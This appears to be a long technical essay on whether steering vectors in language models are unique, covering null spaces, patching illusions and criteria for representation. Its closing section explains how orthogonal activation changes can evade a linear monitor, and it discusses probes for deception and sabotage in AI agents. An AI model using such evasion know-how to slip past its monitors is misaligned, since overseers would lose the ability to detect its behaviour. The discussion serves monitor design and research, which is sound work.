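The choice of layer is a less likely explanation for the gap between advice and code, since Li and colleagues found low cosines at every layer. Layer choice could matter more in the draft comparison of Llama models, which took each vector from the layer where it steered best.

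The studies that found shared structure are also not fully independent, because Li, Nadaf, Haseeb and Tahir, and Weckauff and their colleagues all used the medical, financial and sports datasets released by one research group. These datasets have a similar format and style, which could account for some of the shared structure. Most of the 41 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment don't appear in any of these comparisons.

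A useful next test would be to trace which attention heads matter for misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. If they are the same heads that matter in the advice models, nearly orthogonal directions could still belong to one mechanism. If they are different heads, and replacing the ones that matter in the advice models leaves the code model's misalignment unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence for several mechanisms.

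## Can behavioral tests single out one vector as the right one?

Tests of a model's output alone can't distinguish two steering vectors that always have the same effect on it. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents of this kind. Steering vectors are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the available observations don't determine them uniquely.

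### Adding something inert

Suppose activations have three coordinates and the output has two. The Jacobian **J**, which converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output, has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying **J** by a vector takes the dot product of the vector with each row. The steering vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) both change the output by (2, 1), because the third entry of each row is 0. The null space of **J** is the set of vectors that **J** maps to zero, which here are the multiples of (0, 0, 1).

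Vectors with the same effect can point in very different directions. For example, (2, 1, 0), (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −1) all change the output by (2, 1), but the cosine between the first two is 0.41, and the last two are orthogonal.

The general proof is just as short. For a prompt *x* and a small steering strength α, adding α**v** changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens by about α**J**(*x*)**v**. If **J**(*x*)**v**₀ = 0, then

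**J**(*x*)(**v** + **v**₀) = **J**(*x*)**v** + **J**(*x*)**v**₀ = **J**(*x*)**v**

Any multiple of **v**₀ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as **v** to first order.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a nonzero **v**₀. For a single prompt, the rank of **J** is the number of independent directions that affect the output, and *d* minus that rank is the number of independent inert directions. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens and only a few thousand activation coordinates, so the shape of **J** allows its rank to be *d*, in which case no direction is inert.

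### How much of activation space is inert?

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of activation space is inert in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which those activations varied appreciably, about 60 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. But they didn't measure **J**, and a direction along which activations hardly vary can still have a large effect on the output when someone pushes along it.

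The number of prompts also limits what this method can find. If each prompt contributed one activation, 200 activations could vary along at most 199 independent directions. At least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would then look inert, even if the model used them. The reported percentages also seem to be miscalculated. By the paper's formula, 57 active dimensions out of 4,096 would leave 98.6% inert, not the reported 94.3%. All six reported percentages match the result of dividing by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.

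Jacobians computed from real models suggest that inertness is a matter of degree. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes 768 exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in each of four language models. It fits power laws to their singular values, which measure how strongly the output responds to each direction. A power law falls steadily but never reaches zero. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) splits the directions of an averaged Jacobian for Gemma 2 2B into "live" and "quiet", and tries four cutoffs between 768 and 1,792 live dimensions.

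The evidence for a large, nearly inert space is stronger for a single prompt. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs a matrix that reproduces a model's output for one input, and finds that a few directions in the input embeddings account for nearly all of that output. But a different prompt gives a different matrix. Suppose the rows of **J** for a second prompt are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Then (0, 0, 1) is inert for the first prompt but not for the second, and only the zero vector is inert for both.

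*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its definition of the behavioral null space, which contains only the changes that leave the output the same for every activation in a chosen set. The definition uses no linear approximation. Adding activations to the set can shrink the null space but not enlarge it.

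Venkatesh and Kurapath respond that more prompts won't help, because the model's weights determine which directions are inert, and all prompts share those directions. They illustrate this with a diagram in which every prompt has the same 139 active dimensions, but they don't measure how much the active dimensions of different prompts overlap. If each prompt had 57 active dimensions unrelated to those of the other prompts, 72 prompts would leave no inert directions in Llama. Real prompts surely overlap a good deal, so the true overlap is somewhere between none and complete. Stacking the 768 Jacobians from one model into a single matrix and finding its smallest singular values would give a much better estimate.

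### The experiments on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered both models toward formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each vector **v** as a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts, added it at the middle layer, and scored the output with pretrained classifiers. They then compared steering with **v** to steering with **v** + **v**⊥, where **v**⊥ was a random vector of length 1 orthogonal to **v**.

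Their measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They treat values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average *d* was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait in both models. With 50 vectors, it rose above 0.2 in three of the ten cases, all involving sentiment or politeness, and reached at most 0.29.

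These small differences are weak evidence about null spaces, because a vector of length 1 may be tiny compared with **v**. If **v** had length 10, the added vector would contribute only 1% of the total squared length.

The paper's appendix includes a fairer test, with random orthogonal vectors as long as **v**. It also includes a comparison with no steering, measured by the distance between the models' next-token scores:

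| Trait | Llama: effect of **v** | Llama: further effect of **v**⊥ | Qwen: effect of **v** | Qwen: further effect of **v**⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 119 | 64 | 44 | 41 |
| Sentiment | 88 | 62 | 68 | 63 |
| Truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 113 | 118 |
| Politeness | 117 | 99 | 53 | 53 |
| Agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 76 | 65 |

The random vectors moved the scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as **v** had, so a typical orthogonal direction is far from inert in either model.

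Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same data differently. They point out that adding **v**⊥ to **v** changed the scores less than replacing **v** with a random vector of the same length (0.67 to 0.73 times as much in Qwen). But we should expect this even if none of these vectors is inert. If all three move the scores by the same distance, and **v** and the random vector move them in orthogonal directions, then replacing **v** with the random vector changes the scores by √2 times that distance. Adding **v**⊥ changes them by the distance itself, so the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

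The classifier scores could still be similar if random vectors change the text in ways unrelated to the trait. This is a plausible reason for the small Cohen's *d* values, but it would mean that **v**⊥ is irrelevant to the trait, not that it is undetectable.

#### Two ways of extracting a vector

In another experiment, they compared the difference in means with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet Cohen's *d*, the difference in scores measured in standard deviations, was never above about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and *d* was only 0.19.

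The minus sign means little, because principal component analysis doesn't determine which way the component points. If **p** is the first principal component, so is −**p**, and using −**p** would have given a cosine of +0.54. The similar scores are more surprising, because if the difference in means makes the text more positive, we would expect a vector pointing partly the opposite way to make it less positive. The rest of the principal component may have compensated, but the simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

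The published effect sizes cannot rule this out, because they compare one steered model with another. If **v** raised a trait's score by only 0.15 standard deviations, no steering would also count as equivalent to **v**. The paper does plot scores for strengths from 0 to 3 and states that steering reliably worked. Reporting Cohen's *d* between **v** and no steering for each trait would show how large an effect there was to match.

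A last experiment also used prompts on other topics and in other genres. On the original kind of prompt, the difference between **v** and **v** + **v**⊥ reached a Cohen's *d* of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise in the scores increases the standard deviation and so should usually make *d* smaller.

### Equivalent vectors and alternative vectors

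The proof concerns vectors that share an active part and differ by an inert part, which does nothing when added alone. The basis vectors of a refusal cone are different because each one changes the model's behavior on its own. Such vectors can be orthogonal because of a null space, as (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −1) are if the third coordinate is inert, but they can also be orthogonal without one.

If two vectors differ only by an inert part, adding their difference to the activations should change nothing. Their average should also work as well as either vector, since it has the same active part. The short averages of the code vectors did not work as well as the vectors themselves, so inert additions alone can't explain those vectors.

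How many vectors count as equivalent also depends on how much of the output a researcher compares. If the only measurement is a refusal score, **J** has a single row, which corresponds to the readout direction in the one-readout model. Orthogonal vectors with equal components along that direction then count as equally good refusal vectors, although they might lead to quite different wording. For example, comparing refusal rates would not separate the two MELBO vectors that suppressed refusal in Qwen-14B-Chat, but comparing the full text would, since one led to role-play and the other to talk of simulations.

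### An effect the model doesn't normally produce

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that a direction trained to have a large effect can combine two unrelated directions, neither of which transmits the trait.

They studied activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. To patch along a direction **u** of length 1, the experimenter gives activation **x** the same component along **u** as activation **y**:

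**x**′ = **x** + (**u** · **y** − **u** · **x**)**u**

Suppose that activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 when a prompt has the trait and 0 when it doesn't, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output, but it is 0 for every ordinary prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Now patch from **y** = (1, 0) into **x** = (0, 0):

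| What is patched | Resulting activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal direction detects the trait through the first coordinate and changes the output through the second, so patching along it appears to work even though the model itself never passes the trait to the output at this point in the network. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

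They found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The right answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. The percentages below show how much patching reduced the right name's score advantage over the wrong name. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

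| What is patched | Inside the layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its causally relevant part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 coordinates, and its output weights reduce them to 768, so the activation can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the MLP's output. Removing the part of the trained direction that lies in those dimensions removed most of its effect, as expected from the illusion. The team found such a direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

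The residual stream is less vulnerable. After layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the team found no subspace that every later component ignores, so they had to define the causally relevant part as what three attention heads known to matter for this task can read. The trained direction in the residual stream depended little on anything outside that part. This is reassuring because most steering experiments also use the residual stream, though directions there can still have very unequal effects.

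#### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that nothing keeps the activations from ordinary prompts out of the null space of later weights, so a faithful direction may also have a part that doesn't affect the output. They regard the supposed illusions as facts about how a network distributes information, and think interpretability methods should find them.

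Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. It copies its input into the first and third of three hidden units, leaves the second at 0, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is the right direction. But part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test for illusions would reject the right direction.

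That figure comes from using (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling restores the whole effect, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the problem worse. If the input rises by 1, the hidden activation changes by (1, 0, 1). Patching along the rescaled direction, (0, 0.89, 0.45), adds (0, 0.4, 0.2), which raises the output by 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. Their broader criticism still holds, because the same calculation also gives the full effect for the network's illusory direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

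Wu and colleagues also object that patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that moves the scores nearly halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second set of experiments, on factual recall, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and probably wouldn't generalize. This is a strong objection to the factual recall experiments, but not to the name experiments, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

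The disagreement is partly about what should count as an explanation. The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and patching might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

#### Comparing the part with the whole

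Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a more practical check of patching the whole activation at the same place. This involves no training, so it shows what the model itself transmits there. They prove that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction, as in the two-dimensional example, where the other diagonal contributes −0.5.

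Trained directions often have larger effects. Most of the extra effect disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of making the desired answer as likely as possible. A larger effect alone is therefore not evidence of a better direction.

Their analysis also shows how two nearly orthogonal vectors can perform equally well on a patching test. Just before the output, they measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees between the average change in the activation and the direction to which the answer is most sensitive. When all the prompt pairs share one such sensitive direction and change the activation along one line, patching along either of these directions has the same effect to first order.

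### What could narrow the choice?

Adding the two vectors at equal length would break this tie. The average change is 79.7 degrees from the most sensitive direction, so it pushes the answer only 0.18 times as far. Researchers could therefore prefer the shortest vector that has a given effect. In the linear model, exactly one vector is shortest, and it has no inert part. Among the vectors (2, 1, *t*), it is (2, 1, 0). But this rule favors whatever the output is most sensitive to. In the two-dimensional example of the illusion, it would select the dormant coordinate, which the model never uses.

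To avoid this, researchers could require steered activations to resemble natural ones. The patched activation (0.5, 0.5) would fail this requirement because the second coordinate is otherwise always 0. Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions, including patching along a mean difference, move activations outside their natural distribution. They reduced the problem by penalizing unnatural activations when training a direction. They also note that unnatural activations are harmless for many purposes if their difference from natural ones lies in the null space.

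But a check at the layer of the intervention may not be enough. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the experimenters knew exactly which interventions depended on them. On a task about pronouns, successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Checking whether the answer depended on unusually active neurons in later layers worked much better, unless the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range.

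In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. This suggests that such pathways aren't a widespread problem, although the check would miss most pathways that keep neurons within that range. In most conditions with planted pathways, distributed alignment search used them for 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. Optimized vectors therefore need this check more than a difference in means does.

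Measurements at several layers would narrow the choice further. Two vectors that produce the same text may still change the intermediate layers differently. A researcher could prefer the one whose effects on those layers match the changes that occur when the model shows the trait without steering. Assumptions about how concepts combine can also help. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that, under added assumptions, it is possible to recover a separate steering vector for each concept, though not the vectors' order or length. With weaker assumptions, each recovered vector might change every concept.

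Ablation can distinguish vectors that have the same effect when added. In the earlier example, where the matrix ignores the third coordinate, if the trait appears in the model's activations as (4, 2, 0), ablating (2, 1, 0) removes all of it. Ablating (2, 1, 5), which works just as well for addition, removes only a sixth of it.

But suppose the model's own signal has an inert part and is (4, 2, 10). Ablating (2, 1, 5) removes the whole signal, and ablating (2, 1, 0) removes everything that affects the output. No other vector of the form (2, 1, *t*) exactly cancels the part that affects the output. Addition and ablation together therefore narrow infinitely many candidates to two. The model writes the trait along (2, 1, 5), which a difference in means would find. Later layers read it along (2, 1, 0), which a search for the shortest effective vector would find.

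## Does non-uniqueness show that no single direction represents the trait?

The direction along which a model writes a trait can differ from the one along which later layers read it, and many orthogonal vectors can produce the same behavior. Someone might therefore argue as follows:

1. Several distinct directions each produce the behavior.
2. Nothing favors one of them over the others.
3. A direction represents the trait only if something favors it over the others.
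4. So no single direction represents the trait.

All three premises are open to objection.

### Are the directions really distinct?

Orthogonal vectors may work through a component they share, or their effects may converge a few layers later. In either case, they would be different ways of changing the same thing inside the model. The best evidence for this comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that refusal vectors with cosines as low as 0.10 act through largely the same connections. These vectors mostly change the information that attention heads pass along, not which tokens the heads draw on. Freezing the attention patterns reduced steering performance by only 8.83% across three model families.

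However, directions that converge in later layers are still distinct at the earlier layer, so a trait could have one direction at layer 20 and several at layer 10. A shared component also can't explain every case. If adding **v** raises a readout, adding −**v** lowers it, so **v** and −**v** can't both trigger a behavior by pushing that readout above a threshold.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a behavior that breaks this rule. It tests whether a model notices when an experimenter adds a concept vector to its activations. For pairs of concepts that the model could detect, two opposite steering directions both triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. The figure was only 3.2% for pairs it failed to detect, which suggests that the model wasn't just reporting something odd after any large disturbance. Refusal seems closer to a single readout in this respect, since subtracting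 a refusal vector suppresses refusal.

### Does anything favor one direction?

Several measurements do favor some directions over others. The copies of the code vector had to be nearly three times as long as the original. Refusal directions found by gradient descent lowered TruthfulQA scores less than the difference in means did. Ablating some directions suppresses refusal much better than ablating others. The vector that improved arithmetic was also unusually active on ordinary arithmetic prompts.

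But these measurements may identify different directions. For example, the shortest effective vector can differ from the difference in means. To choose between them, we first have to decide what we want a representation to explain.

Vectors that perform equally well on average can still differ on individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on multiple-choice questions about 36 behaviors, using vectors made from seven types of training prompt. Vectors for the same behavior had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the prompt types. No prompt type was consistently best, and behaviors that were easy to steer with one were usually easy to steer with the others. On individual questions, though, the vectors' effects were much less correlated, and some correlations were negative. So the vectors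 are not interchangeable, although none is clearly the right one.

Braun suggests that the directions are different linear approximations of one nonlinear representation, much as tangents to a curve point in different directions. Steering moved the model away from the target answer on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the prompt type. This is hard to reconcile with a single readout direction **d**, because adding a fixed vector changes **d** · **x** by the same amount for every question.

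The answer format may be partly responsible. A vector that pushes the model toward "Yes" will push it away from the target answer whenever that answer is "No", and Tan and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the variation to biases of this kind. The share of questions that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors, so a single direction may be a good approximation for some behaviors and nearly useless for others.

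The argument also has a gap. If the evidence doesn't favor any direction, it follows only that we can't tell which one represents the trait, just as two suspects can fit the evidence equally well even though one of them is guilty. To conclude that no single direction represents the trait, we would need to show that nothing *in the model* favors one direction, and tests of the model's output can't show that.

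### Does a representation have to be unique?

A library can own two copies of a city map, and both represent the city even though nothing favors either copy. Likewise, if a model really had redundant features for writing code, each could represent code. A direction can therefore represent a trait without being favored over the others, though it would have to be favored to count as *the* representation.

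Another objection is that the representation may be larger than a direction. It could be a subspace, a region or a set of features, and each steering vector would act on only part of it. Similarly, describing a position on a map takes two numbers, which could be distances north and east or distances northeast and northwest. The choice of axes is arbitrary, but the map still represents the position. On this view, no single direction represents the trait, but that is no reason to doubt that the model represents it.

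A large enough subspace contains every direction that works. The whole activation space does, but calling it the representation of refusal would tell us nothing about how the model encodes refusal. We therefore need some criterion for what counts as a representation, whatever its shape.

### Criteria for representation, applied to refusal

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* draws three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

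On this account, the representation is the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs, and a direction is one way of decoding that pattern. Harding doesn't expect any single decoder to match exactly how later layers use the information, so on this view it isn't surprising that several directions work.

The usual way to test whether a direction carries information about a trait is to train a classifier on the activations and check it on new inputs. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether any given prompt is harmful. If the component along the refusal direction correctly classifies 90% of the prompts in each group, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the classification provides 0.53 bits of information. The difference-in-means direction for refusal should pass this test easily, but many other directions should too.

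It's less clear whether the information is about harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often use the refusal direction to predict harmfulness, but they found that a model may internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

Harding tests whether a model uses information about a property with an ablation that meets three conditions. The ablation must reduce the information about that property available to every plausible decoder, leave information about other properties roughly unchanged, and make the model's output worse in the expected way. For refusal, the model should start answering harmful requests rather than writing nonsense.

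The 2024 refusal direction meets the last condition, but no direction is clearly best on the other two. Ablating the difference in means is more thorough, because ablating any other single direction at that layer leaves some difference between the two groups' average activations. The directions found by gradient descent seem more precise, judging by their smaller side effects.

Harding criticizes iterative nullspace projection because it ignores nonlinear decoders and may also remove information about other properties. Ablating one refusal direction has the same two weaknesses. If the ablation has no effect, the later layers may be decoding the information in another way.

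Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. We could set its harmfulness signal to the value typical of harmless requests, changing as little else as possible. If the model then answered, Harding's test would count the original activation as misrepresenting the request as harmful. If the signal was already low, the mistake must have occurred elsewhere.

This makes sense for harmfulness, but it's hard to say what it would mean to misrepresent *refusal*. A signal that makes the model refuse is more like an instruction than a description, and an instruction can be bad but not false. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) distinguishes states that are supposed to fit the world from states that the world is supposed to fit, and offers an account only of the first kind. A pure refusal signal may belong to the second kind, in which case it could control refusal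 without representing any fact about the request.

Under Yetman's own conditions, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. The conditions don't include misrepresentation, and the behavior needn't be successful. For example, someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. Neither Harding nor Yetman requires that only one state meet the conditions, so their accounts don't support the premise that a representation must be unique.

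### Subspaces, regions and latents

The day of the week is a clear example of a representation that needs more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature as irreducibly multidimensional if, roughly, no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as separate features for dog breeds would be.

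Researchers found the seven days of the week arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The circle can't be split into two independent one-dimensional features, because a day's horizontal position gives a lot of information about its vertical position, however the axes are rotated. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. These models clearly represent the day of the week, even though no single direction represents it.

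Even here, one can infer more from the geometry than the model represents. Engels and colleagues found that adding a time of day shifts the activation toward a neighboring day, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did.

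Gupta and colleagues then had the model predict what hour a train leaves. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the prediction, but moving it off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary text, the activations formed seven clusters with few activations between them. They conclude that the model has seven separate states, which happen to lie on a circle.

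Similarly, the fact that steering works with nearly every direction in a concept cone doesn't show that ordinary prompts produce activations throughout the cone. Researchers could check this by measuring where the activations on refused prompts fall within a refusal cone.

#### Regions

Another option is to describe the region that the activations occupy. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, use conceptors, which are unrelated to concept cones despite the name. A conceptor is a matrix that describes a cloud of activations as an ellipsoid:

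**C** = **R**(**R** + α⁻²**I**)⁻¹

Here **R** is the average of **xx**ᵀ over the example activations, **I** is the identity matrix, and α controls how much variation the conceptor keeps. Steering replaces an activation **x** with β**Cx**, where β is a scaling factor. Along an axis of the ellipsoid where the squared activations average λ, **C** multiplies the component by λ/(λ + α⁻²). With α = 0.1, the value that generally worked best, an axis with λ = 900 keeps 90% of its component, while one with λ = 10 keeps 9%. The conceptor therefore shrinks the components that are typically small in the examples, whereas a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount.

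On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, conceptors reached 53% accuracy at producing antonyms, compared with 31% for the stronger of two versions of vector addition, and 61% at translating English words into French, compared with 34%. For capitalizing words, the gain was about one percentage point. These tasks are much simpler than refusal. A conceptor for 4,096-dimensional activations also has 4,096 times as many entries as a vector, so better steering is weak evidence that the model represents tasks as ellipsoids.

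Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into many regions, each with its own center and directions of variation. This method often steered better than sparse autoencoders in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Differences between regions in the directions that matter, if they exist, could help explain why the same vector had opposite effects on different prompts in Braun's experiments.

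#### Latents

A sparse autoencoder divides activations into a definite list of features, but the list depends on the autoencoder, so this doesn't resolve the non-uniqueness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features, called latents, are complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (none can be split further).

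To test completeness, they inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information. To test atomicity, they trained a second autoencoder on the latents' directions, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Autoencoders are trained to keep few latents active, which helps explain why larger ones learn such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder could use six latents and activate two for a blue square. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one. Both describe the same activations, so the number of latents for blue squares depends on which autoencoder we choose. The same would be true of refusal. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing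 the size that suits the task, and they leave open whether a unique set of units exists.

### What difference does it make in practice?

Someone who only wants to make a model refuse needs one direction that works, whether or not it represents anything. Preventing or detecting a behavior is harder, because it also requires accounting for other ways the model can produce that behavior. In Gemma, for example, ablating one direction reversed nearly all safety refusals but few refusals of other kinds.

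Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when **r** · **x**, the component of the activation **x** along a unit vector **r**, exceeds a threshold. A change to the activation at a right angle to **r** leaves the reading at that layer unchanged, even if it causes the behavior the monitor is meant to detect. Moving the monitor to a later layer helps if the effects of different steering directions have converged by then, but it may leave less time to intervene.

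A monitor could instead measure the length of the activation's component in a subspace that contains several directions known to produce the behavior, but it would also pick up more noise. If ordinary variation is independent and equally large in each direction, a one-dimensional monitor needs a threshold of 2.6 standard deviations to keep false alarms at 1%, while a ten-dimensional monitor needs 4.8. The ten-dimensional monitor would therefore miss some weak signals that a one-dimensional monitor would catch if it measured the right direction.

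Research on deception shows the same tradeoff. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) evaluated deception classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Using a single classifier for all types of deception improved AUC by 0.032, while using the best classifier for each type improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because they chose the best classifiers with hindsight, although tests on synthetic data suggest that the gain is achievable when the type of deception is known in advance.

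But broader training data can make a general monitor much better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained classifiers to detect falsehoods and used them to monitor AI agents for sabotage. Their performance was still improving at the full 152,980 training examples. After sabotage began, one classifier on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. A monitor's training data should therefore cover many routes, but the monitor doesn't need a separate detector for each one.

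A direction that detects a trait well may control it poorly. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found such differences for deception. It also cites Galeone and colleagues (2026), who found that the direction for whether a model recognizes a subject was orthogonal to the direction for refusing to answer questions about it.

Developers could search for orthogonal steering vectors to look for cases a monitor misses. They would train a vector to produce the unwanted behavior while keeping it orthogonal to every direction the monitor reads. If a vector of ordinary length produces the behavior and the monitor doesn't flag it, they could add that vector's direction to the monitor and search again. A failed search would not prove that the monitor catches every way of producing the behavior.
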